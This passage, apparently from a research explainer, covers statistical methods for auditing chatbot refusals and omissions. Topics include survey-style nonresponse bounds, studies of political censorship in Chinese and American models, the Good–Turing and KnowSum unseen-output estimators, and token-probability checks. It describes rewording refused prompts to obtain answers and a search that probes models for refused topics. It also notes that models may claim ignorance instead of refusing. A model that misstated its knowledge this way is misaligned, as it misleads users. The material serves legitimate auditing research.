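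If the auditor has to report a single figure, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint, here 27.8%. Leaving aside sampling error, it can't be wrong by more than 6.4 points, whereas the observed 24.6% could be wrong by almost 10. They also propose a total margin of error, which combines sampling error with the worst case for nonresponse:

½ √(*P*² / *N* + (1 − *P*)²),

where *P* is the response rate and *N* is the number of answers. For the example it is 6.6 points. With 100 times as many prompts it would be 6.4, since a larger sample reduces only the first term.

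These limits are of little use when almost nobody answers. A 2024 *New York Times*/Siena College poll surveyed 1,532 voters, with a response rate of about 1.4%. The published margin of sampling error was 2.8 points, but the formula gives about 49 points with no assumptions about the people who didn't respond. The limits are often much narrower in chatbot audits. If a chatbot refuses 3% of prompts, they are only three points apart.

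### Asking the nonrespondents again

The surest way to learn about nonrespondents is to get answers from some of them. Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Non-response follow-up for business surveys*, trace the method to a 1946 paper by Hansen and Hurwitz. Statisticians mail out a questionnaire, wait for replies, and then send interviewers to a random subsample of the people who haven't replied. Each person in the subsample represents several nonrespondents.

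In the example, the auditor might pick 32 of the 128 refused prompts at random and find a way to get answers to all of them. About 67% of those answers should be critical, because most of the refused prompts are sensitive. The combined estimate is 0.872 × 24.6% + 0.128 × 66.9% = 30%. This works even if the answers are not missing at random, because a random subsample represents all of the refusals.

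The method requires everyone in the subsample to answer, which Neusy and colleagues call unrealistic today, though a survey can come close. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey in two states with response rates of 27% and 39%. The researchers drew a second sample of 1,300 nonrespondents, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from more than 90%.

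For a chatbot, the counterpart is to resubmit a subsample of the refused prompts in other wordings or languages. The subsample has to be random because the prompts that are easiest to reword may also be the mildest. Even if only half of the subsample gets an answer, the gap between the worst-case limits shrinks from 12.8 points to about 6.4, plus some sampling error.

Rewording a prompt can change what the chatbot says as well as whether it answers. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, warn that calling Ai Weiwei a "pro-democracy activist" instead of an "artist" may affect the censorship an audit observes. An auditor can check for this by rewording some prompts that the chatbot already answers. If the new wording makes those answers more critical, it probably had the same effect on the follow-up answers.

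### Where the analogy with surveys fails

A survey usually gets one outcome from each person, so statisticians have to use a statistical model to estimate that person's response propensity, the probability that they respond. An auditor can measure a chatbot's propensity by repeating the prompt. Pan and Xu asked most of their chatbots each question in 100 separate conversations. If a chatbot answers a prompt 40 times out of 100, its propensity for that prompt is probably between 30% and 50%, and more repeats would narrow the range. Each repeat costs little, and earlier conversations don't affect later answers unless the product has a memory feature.

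The second difference makes audits harder. A voter who won't tell a pollster how they voted still has an answer, but a chatbot may have no settled answer to a prompt it refuses. Its output distribution for that prompt might consist almost entirely of refusals, and any content it produces after rewording is a response to a different prompt. The "true" 30% in the example is therefore meaningful only if the auditor specifies how to obtain the full answers, for instance by switching off a filter or rewording the prompts. Two such methods could give different figures that are both correct.

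### Refusals and omissions about political figures

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of nonresponse in 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. They prompted each model with "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats, soldiers and political scientists, in whichever of the six official UN languages the model supported. This gave 156,486 answers. The models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced many of them, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's products.

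Noels and colleagues sorted refusals into three types.

| Type of refusal | How they detected it | Models that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The service returned a moderation error and no answer | DeepSeek and Gemini |
| Canned | The same refusal text came back for many different people | GigaChat, YandexGPT and, rarely, Wenxiaoyan |
| Generated | A second model judged the answer to be a refusal, and the text was not one of the repeated ones | All, but most often YandexGPT, Qwen and Mistral |

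An error or a canned message suggests a separate filter around the model, while a generated refusal more likely comes from the model's training. A developer could remove the filter without retraining the model.

Refusals made up 3.3% of all answers but were unevenly spread. The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused often in Russian, and most often when asked about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese, refused more questions about people born in China than about others. Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Noels and colleagues read this as a sign that some companies adapt moderation to a domestic audience, although many models showed no such pattern. Claude and GPT-4o, for example, refused more in Chinese than in other languages.

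Some of the refusals were not censorship in any ordinary sense. The second model counted an answer from Gemini as a refusal because Gemini pointed out that two well-known men are called Michael Collins. Mistral declined to describe "Clara Petei", a misspelling of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's companion.

Noels and colleagues left out of their analysis a further 8.8% of answers that described the wrong person or were otherwise unreliable. For an auditor, those answers are missing too, and counting them along with the refusals would widen the worst-case limits from 3.3 to 12.1 points.

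### Defining an omission by what other models mention

To find omissions, Noels and colleagues used a separate model to record whether each answer described the person as helping or harming each of a long list of norms, drawn from the UN's development goals, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a set of international crimes. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid answer mentioned the same point about a person, such as a role in war crimes, leaving it out counted as an omission.

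In English, for instance, this method produced at least one agreed accusation of a crime for 310 people born in developed countries other than the United States. GPT-4o left out at least one such accusation for 9% of them. Claude, YandexGPT and Wenxiaoyan tended to have the highest omission rates. Wenxiaoyan, a Chinese model, seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted information about them, so an audit that counted only refusals would have missed these omissions.

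Answer length may explain part of this. The same three models gave the shortest answers, on average less than half as long as DeepSeek's, and Noels and colleagues did not control for length. A short answer has to leave out more, whether or not the subject is sensitive. An auditor could check whether the same answers also omit harmless facts, such as a birthplace or a university. If only the sensitive facts are missing, length does not explain the omissions.

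A more serious problem with using agreement between models as the standard is that it misses any omission shared by three or more of the 14 models. A fact becomes part of the standard only if 80% of the models mention it, which requires at least 12 of the 14. If three models leave it out, at most 11 mention it, so the fact is excluded from the standard and none of the three has an omission recorded against it. The panel contained exactly three Chinese models, so the method could not detect anything that all three left out. Dropping models that refused doesn't help, because three omissions are always more than 20% of a panel of 14 or fewer.

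The effect is probably strongest where omissions would be most interesting. The models agreed on an accusation or a point of praise about crime for only 9 of the 57 people born in China (16%), compared with 102 of the 408 born elsewhere in Asia (25%). Low agreement could mean there was little to say about those people, or that several models omitted the same things. Noels and colleagues also note the opposite risk, that a mostly Western panel may overstate omissions by non-Western models, because the panel determines what counts as worth mentioning.

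A standard from outside the panel would avoid the circularity. Everyone in the study has a Wikipedia article in all six languages, so an auditor could require any fact that appears in, say, four of the six articles. The list of required facts would still have undercoverage, but a model's failure to mention a fact could not remove that fact from the list.

Refusal and omission rates also need to be read together, because Noels and colleagues calculate omission rates only for people the model agreed to discuss. A model with a lower omission rate can therefore withhold a fact more often overall if it refuses more often. For example, a model that refuses to discuss 30% of people and omits a key fact for 5% of the rest provides that fact for 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% of people. A model that never refuses but omits the fact for 20% of people provides it for 80%.

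### Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer

Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the auditor has direct evidence of an omission and needs no panel of other models. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used this method to audit DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They asked the model in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. For comparison, they asked about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 wildfires on Maui.

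The model gave an error or a blank for only 12 of the 646 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none. This happened more often with specific events than with general themes. None of the 20 comparison topics produced either result.

Twenty topics are too few to settle the comparison. If the model dropped all the topic words 11.1% of the time whatever the subject, 20 answers in a row would still keep at least one about 9% of the time. A finer measure, the share of topic words in the reasoning that also appeared in the answer, gives better evidence. This share was lower for the sensitive topics, and the difference was statistically significant for both events (*p* = 0.001) and themes (*p* = 0.029). Counting words has a weakness, though, since an answer can discuss a protest without repeating the words of the prompt.

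Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated its reply as the answer that R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency", "policy" and "fact" often appeared in V3's replies and not in R1's. But so did "dimension" and "core", which suggests that some of the difference is stylistic. The comparison also can't detect content that both models leave out.

The reasoning also cannot reveal a fact that it omits. About a quarter of the prompts on Chinese history triggered suppression, yet the answers in that group closely resembled the expected ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may already have drifted away from the question. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost every refusal from a smaller DeepSeek model came without reasoning.

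### Refusals by Chinese models and by others

In an audit published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, Pan and Xu compared four models from Chinese developers with five from American ones. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek and GPT-4o date from 2025, and the other seven models from 2023.

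Refusal rates are hard to interpret without knowing how refusals were counted. The figure of 36% for DeepSeek and the 1.9% that Qiu and colleagues found come from audits that used different questions and different definitions. Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks as outright refusals, while Pan and Xu also counted short replies containing phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot". An apology that mentions nothing from the prompt could fall into Qiu and colleagues' other category, answers with all the topic words missing.

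The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals, and some gave more completely wrong answers. DeepSeek had the highest rate, about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another answered a question about internet censorship by saying that the government manages the internet according to law, without mentioning the system that blocks foreign websites.

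China's rules give developers a reason to restrict answers. The Interim Measures of 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and services offered to the public that could influence opinion need a security assessment before launch. According to a Carnegie Endowment report quoted by Pan and Xu, the regulator's audits focus on "high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive queries. By November 2025, 611 services had completed the mandatory registration, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* from CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia.

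Pan and Xu do not claim that the rules caused the refusals. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Measures took effect, and it refused far less than the other Chinese models. That is consistent with the rules causing refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins may instead account for the difference.

American models also have political gaps. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study of requests for critical flyers and poems about governments and leaders. It compares refusal rates across jurisdictions and warns that applications built on these models could spread restrictions that reflect some governments' efforts to stifle criticism. In an example from PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude wrote a pamphlet critical of Donald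 Trump or King Charles III when asked, but declined to write one about the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or the leader of China. Only the target changed, so the refusals can't be due to an inability to write pamphlets.

### Finding refused topics that nobody listed

All of these audits start from a list of people or topics the auditors expected to be sensitive. Rager and colleagues tried to find refused topics without such a list. Their program gets a model to name subjects it might avoid, then tests each one with several ordinary requests. If the model refuses at least half of those requests, the program counts the topic as refused and uses it to find related ones, as a web crawler follows links from page to page.

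They first tried it on Tulu 3, an open model whose safety training data is public and covers 36 topics that the model should decline. According to the abstract, the search found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the results by category add up to 30, which matches the recall of 0.83 given in the text. Asking the model to list what it wouldn't discuss found only slightly fewer topics, 28 (a recall of 0.77 in the paper), and needed fewer prompts.

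The test also illustrates shared blind spots. Simply asking found 28 refused topics, all of them among the 30 that the search found. The capture–recapture formula from the previous section therefore gives 30 × 28 / 28 = 30, which would suggest that no refused topics remained. But both methods had missed six more, most of them mild, such as requests in which the user shares a dream or asks the chatbot for personal recommendations.

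The search was more useful on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It found refusals about Taiwan, human rights, protests and other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. None of these came up when Rager and colleagues asked the model for a list.

Rager and colleagues also found refusals in a model whose maker had tested it and found none. Perplexity had retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove political censorship and checked the result with a fixed set of questions. The full-precision model did answer questions on the sensitive topics, but a compressed version, which stores each of the model's numbers in 8 bits to save memory, refused ten groups of topics that the full version answered. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the public service was running the compressed version, and the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Its original test missed the refusals because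 it was run on a different version of the model from the one people were using, so a longer list of questions would not have helped.

The search detects refusals but not silent omissions. It also needs more control over the model's output than most popular commercial services offer, so outside auditors can't run it on every product.

### Telling withheld content from unknown content

A chatbot that doesn't mention an event may be withholding it or may never have learned about it. The chatbot's statements about itself are weak evidence of which is true. *The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff* describes a man over 65 who gets a call from a survey of older people and might find it easier to claim that he is too young than to refuse. A chatbot's reply "I have no information about this person" can likewise be a false claim given in place of a refusal.

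It is much easier to show that a model has learned a fact than to show that it hasn't. One correct, detailed answer, in any language or wording, is enough to show that it has, provided that the answer did not come from an online search or from the prompt. A hundred failures could mean either that the model lacks the fact or that it has learned the fact but omits it or refuses to give it. Repeated attempts are therefore worth making even when the model nearly always refuses, and visible reasoning that contains the missing fact is equally good evidence.

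When the auditor finds no such answer, they can ask about less sensitive subjects that are about as obscure. Ignorance should affect both kinds of subject, while withholding should affect mainly the sensitive ones. Pan and Xu used 30 of their 145 questions this way, and the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on those 30. They also compared languages. If gaps in Chinese-language training data were the whole explanation, the Chinese models should have refused much less in English. They refused somewhat less, but the difference between languages was far smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

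The control questions need to cover subjects that are as well documented as the sensitive ones. Less has been written about a little-known dissident than about a famous leader, so a chatbot could fail on the dissident because it lacks information, even if it withholds nothing. Pan and Xu's less-sensitive topics include regulations, historical events and top leaders, which are probably better documented than many of the dissidents, so their comparison may overstate how much of the difference is due to withholding.

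A related model can provide stronger evidence that a model still has the information it refuses to give. DeepSeek built the model that Rager and colleagues searched by further training Llama-3.3-70B, an American model. Llama answered requests on all the groups of China-related topics that the DeepSeek version refused. The information was therefore there before the extra training, which was aimed mainly at reasoning and is unlikely to have erased all of it. The Perplexity case is clearer still, because the two versions differed only in how precisely they stored the same numbers.

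Invented answers, such as calling Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist, are the hardest to classify. Pan and Xu treat a completely wrong answer as a possible sign of censorship but acknowledge that it can also come from sparse training data. Asking the same question many times may help, because a model that sometimes gives the right biography has the information, while one that invents a different profession each time more likely lacks it.

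Censorship of the training data also makes it harder to tell whether a model is withholding information or never learned it. Pan and Xu point out that years of deletion have left little about protests and other collective action in Chinese-language text, so a model trained on it may have nothing to withhold. State media can fill some of this gap. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that found several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. A model can learn the official account of an event from such media and repeat it without refusing anything. Removing its filters would not bring back the other accounts, because it never learned them.

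## Estimating unseen outputs from repeated samples

Most of the methods so far compare a model's answers with something else, such as a list of topics, other models' answers or the model's own reasoning. An auditor who has only repeated samples from one model can still use the outputs that appear once or twice to estimate how much the samples have missed.

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot to name a festival in 1,000 separate conversations. A few famous festivals make up most of the answers, but 40 festivals appear exactly once and another 10 exactly twice. Any of the 40 could easily have failed to appear, so the sample has probably missed other festivals that the chatbot names about as rarely. If every festival had appeared at least 20 times, there would be little reason to expect more.

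### The chance that the next output is new

Alan Turing and I. J. Good made this idea precise during their codebreaking work in the Second World War. Turing never published it but gave Good permission to do so, according to *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*. Their formula estimates the missing mass, the total probability of the types (here, festivals) that have not appeared in the sample.

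To see how it works, take one answer out of the 1,000 and ask whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999. It would have been new only if its festival appears exactly once in the full sample, which is true of 40 answers. So after 999 samples, the chance that the next answer is new is about 40/1,000, or 4%, and one more sample barely changes that. If *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of types seen once,

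missing mass ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*.

The algebra gives the same result. A type with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* samples with probability *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Summing over all types and dividing by *n* gives the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which is the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 samples. This holds for any number of types and any distribution of the model's probability among them.

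Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives a formula for the typical error, where *f*<sub>2</sub> is the number of types seen twice:

√{ [2*f*<sub>2</sub>/*n* + (*f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*)(1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*)] / *n* }.

For the festivals this is about 0.8 percentage points, so the missing mass is probably between 2.5% and 5.5%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for every distribution but is much looser. With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, it allows an error of about 16 percentage points.

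The 3/*n* bound from the first section would be 0.3% here, but it applies only to a festival, or a set of festivals, that the auditor named before sampling. The missing mass is the total probability of everything the sample happened to miss, so it can be much larger.

### A minimum number of unseen types

The missing mass does not measure how many festivals share that 4%. Ecologists estimate such counts with a lower bound that Anne Chao published in 1984. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) lists this bound among the classical tools for estimating what a sample has missed.

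Let λ be the number of times a type should appear in the sample on average, which is *n* times its probability. For a rare type, the chance of appearing zero times is about e<sup>−λ</sup>, once λe<sup>−λ</sup>, and twice ½λ²e<sup>−λ</sup>. Adding each of these up over all types gives the expected values of *f*<sub>0</sub> (the number of unseen types), *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, says that (∑λe<sup>−λ</sup>)² can't exceed ∑e<sup>−λ</sup> × ∑λ²e<sup>−λ</sup>. In terms of the expected counts, *f*<sub>1</sub>² ≤ *f*<sub>0</sub> × 2*f*<sub>2</sub>, so

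*f*<sub>0</sub> ≥ *f*<sub>1</sub>² / (2*f*<sub>2</sub>).

For the festivals, this gives 40²/20 = 80, so at least 80 festivals probably remain unseen. The bound is exact when all the rare types are equally likely. If the chatbot had 132 rare festivals, each with a probability of one in 2,000, then 1,000 samples would on average miss 80 of them, include 40 once and 10 twice.

If the probabilities are uneven, there are more unseen types, and no sample can set an upper limit on how many. The chatbot might be able to produce another 10,000 festivals, each with a probability of one in a billion. They would add only 0.001 percentage points to the missing mass, and the sample would almost certainly contain none of them. The bound of 80 also depends partly on chance. It would be 114 if 7 festivals, rather than 10, had appeared twice, and 62 if 13 had.

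### Predicting what more samples would find

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, describe the formula that Good and Toulmin later found for this problem. If the new sample is *t* times as large as the old one, the expected number of new types is about

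*tf*<sub>1</sub> − *t*²*f*<sub>2</sub> + *t*³*f*<sub>3</sub> − …

This estimate comes from the same sums as Chao's bound. A type is new in the second sample if it is absent from the first, which has probability e<sup>−λ</sup>, and present in the second, which has probability 1 − e<sup>−*t*λ</sup>. Expanding the second probability as a power series and summing the product of the two over all types gives the alternating sum. For Corbet, *t* = 1 and the estimate is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species.

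The formula works well up to *t* = 1, which doubles the total sample, but fails beyond that because the powers of *t* grow so fast. At *t* = 3, a single species caught ten times would subtract 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 from the prediction. The smoothed Good–Turing estimator avoids this by giving less weight to later terms, in effect cutting the sum off at a random point and averaging over many cutoffs. Errors from different cutoffs tend to alternate in sign, so averaging cancels much of them.

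Orlitsky and colleagues proved that smoothing gives reliable predictions up to a *t* proportional to the logarithm of *n*, and that no method can do better for every distribution. Increasing *n* from 1,000 to a million therefore only doubles the largest reliable *t*. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) shows that, at a fixed *t*, the best possible mean squared error shrinks like *n*<sup>−2/(*t*+1)</sup>, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the typical error takes four times as many samples at *t* = 1 and about a thousand times as many at *t* = 9.

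Going further requires an assumption about the rare types. *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021) studies a common one, that their probabilities follow a power law. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) shows that a very simple version does well. For a sample containing *S* types, it sets α = *f*<sub>1</sub>/*S* and predicts *S*[(1 + *t*)<sup>α</sup> − 1] new ones. The prediction will be wrong if the probabilities don't follow a power law. If the 1,000 answers had named 200 festivals, α would be 0.2, and another 100,000 answers should reveal about 300 more.

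### Counting duplicates in GANs

Repeated outputs can also show how small a model's range is. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. In general, a sample of about √*N* items from *N* equally likely ones has a good chance of containing a duplicate. So if samples of size *s* usually contain a duplicate, *N* is probably no more than about *s*².

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used this to test image generators. They generated a batch of images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, looked at those pairs for near-duplicates, and repeated this with new batches. For a GAN trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests the GAN could produce at most 400² = 160,000 different faces. A different design, ALI, needed batches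 of 1,000, which suggests about a million faces. Another GAN, trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, produced a duplicate within 50 cars but needed 500 aeroplanes. The same rule suggests it could produce about 2,500 different cars, fewer than the 6,000 car photographs in the dataset.

The model had not simply memorised its training images, because the ones most similar to the duplicates still looked quite different from them. However, a duplicate doesn't always mean that a model can produce only a small range of images. A model that produces one image 10% of the time will probably repeat it within 20 samples, even if it can produce billions of others. Arora and Zhang regard such unevenness as itself a failure. The test also needs sharp pictures, and was inconclusive for a blurrier type of generator. Its results are for GANs from 2017, not current image models.

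### KnowSum and the theorems that models don't mention

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the smoothed estimator to language models. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Query the model many times with the same prompt. For theorems, they sent it 30,000 times and asked for 20 theorems each time. For diseases, they sent it 3,000 times and asked for 50.
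2. Verify each answer. A theorem had to match a page on Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki, and a disease had to match an entry in the Human Disease Ontology. Without this step, invented names would inflate the estimate, since many of them would appear only once.
3. Cluster the answers, so that "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem" count as one.
4. Count how many theorems appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
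5. Extrapolate from the first *k* of these counts (6, 8 or 10 of them) to a further sample 100 times as large, and add the result to the number already seen.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-V3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| LLaMA-V3-3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
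| Mistral-7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

The models rank differently by estimated total than by number of theorems named. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o but has a lower estimated total, and falls from third place to sixth. Gemini named the fewest theorems but overtakes Claude and DeepSeek. Two models that named similar numbers of theorems can have very different estimates, because the estimate depends on how many of those theorems were rare.

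These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The totals are doubtful even for the models tested, because *t* = 100 is far beyond the range in which the estimator is reliable. Li, Xin and colleagues' predictions matched hidden portions of the data well, but they tested this only up to *t* = 3. At *t* = 100, some of the estimates contradict each other. Mistral-7B's estimated total is 1,723 for diseases that affect a particular part of the body but only 1,276 for diseases of all kinds, which include the first group. The estimates for DeepSeek and Gemini are likewise higher for theorems alone than for theorems, lemmas, laws and similar results combined.

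Li, Xin and colleagues chose *t* = 100 partly because the estimates stopped growing at around *t* = 80. But the estimate would flatten even if the model had thousands of theorems it had not yet produced, because with *k* fixed, the weight on theorems seen once can never exceed *k*, however large *t* becomes. Eriksson warns against confusing the number of types that further sampling will reveal with the number that exist, and KnowSum's "total knowledge" is at best an estimate of the number that further sampling will reveal.

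### What the estimate leaves out

"Knowledge" also overstates what KnowSum measures. Its estimate of the number of theorems Claude 3.7 Sonnet knows is a sixth of its estimate for Mistral-7B, a much smaller and older model, probably because Claude gave less varied answers to the same prompt. Clearer instructions, longer requested lists, a higher temperature and turning off nucleus sampling all raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. The estimate therefore describes what one model could still produce from one prompt with one set of settings.

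An estimate of a model's unseen outputs applies only to the kind of writing that was sampled. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write more than 1.1 million poems. Only the three Gemma models used the words "initially", "remarkably" or "relatively". The other 13 never used them in roughly 900,000 poems, though they would surely use such ordinary words in an essay.

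None of these estimators can detect structural absences. A type that has no chance of appearing adds nothing to *f*<sub>1</sub>, so a model with a very narrow range can look almost fully explored. When Li, Xin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 a thousand times to invent a job it might like, it gave only 7 different jobs, and KnowSum estimated a total of 10. That is probably a fair prediction of what the model would say if asked again, but people could name far more jobs.

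*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) studies systems that generate ideas, check them and retrain on the results. It points out that Good–Turing estimates only what the latest batch missed, which can include false ideas and ones that earlier batches had already found. The missing mass therefore doesn't measure how much remains to be discovered.

### Lists and clusters

The estimators assume independent samples, but items in a list depend on each other because a model usually avoids repeating itself. If an auditor took all the samples from a single list of 1,000 theorems, for example, each theorem would appear once and the estimated missing mass, *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*, would be 100%, no matter how many theorems the model can produce.

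The remedy is to collect many lists and treat each list as one sample. The number of theorems that appear in exactly one list, divided by the number of lists, estimates how many new theorems the next list will contain. Eriksson compares this to buying packs of trading cards, where the packs are independent but the cards within a pack are not, and shows that the Good–Toulmin formula remains accurate if the packs are of limited size. KnowSum's use of lists is therefore less of a problem than its long extrapolation. Margins of error are harder to fix because Eriksson's method for calculating them for short extrapolations works only for single items. Treating 30,000 lists of 20 as 600,000 independent answers could make the margin too small.

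The results also depend on which outputs the auditor counts as the same. Suppose 10 of the 40 festivals seen once are other names for famous ones. Merging them reduces *f*<sub>1</sub> to 30, the missing mass to 3% and Chao's bound from 80 to 45. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups outputs by wording, which counts paraphrases as different outputs, so it treats its missing-mass figures as upper bounds. Merging too much makes the estimates too low, because a rare festival disappears from the count if the auditor mistakes it for a common one. An auditor can repeat the calculation with stricter and looser rules for merging and report the range.

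### Small samples and better estimators

Several later studies use these estimators to judge how uncertain a chatbot is about a question. They estimate how many different meanings its answers could have, often from only about ten answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that with so few answers, the Good–Turing version predicts that nothing is missing if no meaning appears exactly once, and gives no estimate if every answer has a different meaning. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines the counts with information about how similar the answers are, which helped most when there were the fewest answers.

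With larger samples, it is hard to improve much on the original Good–Turing formula. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, had a program search for a better estimator for each sample. These estimators had about 80% of Good–Turing's mean squared error, so their typical error was only about 10% smaller. Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025), in *Besting Good–Turing*, proved that Good–Turing is not the best way to estimate each type's probability, and their alternative did better on English text and US census data. This result matters more to an auditor estimating a model's whole output distribution than to one estimating only the missing mass.

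An auditor who recalculates the missing mass after every batch and stops as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for developers who want to estimate the chance of a kind of failure they have not yet seen in testing. For each possible value of that chance, its algorithm tracks an imaginary bet that the true value is lower. The bet gains a little with every test that reveals no new kind of failure and loses when one appears. Once the winnings are large enough, the algorithm rules that value out. The resulting upper limit is valid no matter how often developers check it or when they stop.

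On records of real sessions with AI coding assistants, this limit was tighter than a Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checking. It was also tighter than the uncorrected Good–Turing limit, which is valid for only a single check. The method can also correct for test tasks that differ from real use if the developer knows how they differ. A cheap automated judge can label most of the outputs, but developers still have to check some of the labels themselves.

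## Measuring the probability a language model gives to a named output

Good–Turing estimates suggest how much a sample has missed, but they don't identify the missing outputs. An auditor who has a particular output in mind, such as the name of a festival that a chatbot never mentions, can calculate its probability directly if the model's token probabilities are available.

### Multiplying token probabilities

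A language model writes one token at a time. The probability of a whole text is therefore the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the end:

P(*x*) = P(*x*<sub>1</sub>) × P(*x*<sub>2</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>) × P(*x*<sub>3</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) × …

Suppose the prompt is "Name a festival" and the auditor wants the probability of the answer "Eisteddfod", a Welsh festival of poetry and music.

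| Token | Probability, given what came before | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Eis | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| tedd | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| fod | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| (end of answer) | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Whole answer | 0.00053 | −7.53 |

The model should give this answer about once in 1,900 conversations, so a sample of 1,000 conversations would miss it 59% of the time. A single run of the model gives all four probabilities, and this would be no harder if the answer were a million times rarer.

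The separate factors also show that nearly all of the improbability here comes from the first token. After "Eis", the model usually finishes the word, so it has learned the word but seldom starts it. An auditor can check for withheld content in a similar way, by supplying the opening "In 2010 Liu Xiaobo won the" and reading the probability of "Nobel". If that probability is high, and much higher than after the same opening with other names, the model has learned the fact, even if it refuses every question about him.

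Long texts always have tiny probabilities, even when they are ordinary prose. For example, a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.3 each have a joint probability of about 5 × 10<sup>−53</sup>. Auditors therefore add up the logarithms of the token probabilities and divide by the length of the text. Dividing by the number of words or characters is safer than dividing by the number of tokens, because tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) tend to break unfamiliar words into more pieces.

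### Comparing dialects and subjects

To compare two dialects, an auditor can collect pairs of passages that say the same thing, one in each dialect, and compare their scores. A lower score for one dialect doesn't prove under-production, since the dialect may also be rare in the reference distribution. But rarity can explain only a limited part of the gap. If a share *r* of the reference texts are in the dialect, a faithful model gives a passage at least *r* times its probability given the dialect. Rarity therefore lowers the passage's log-probability by at most ln(1/*r*) in total, however long the passage is.

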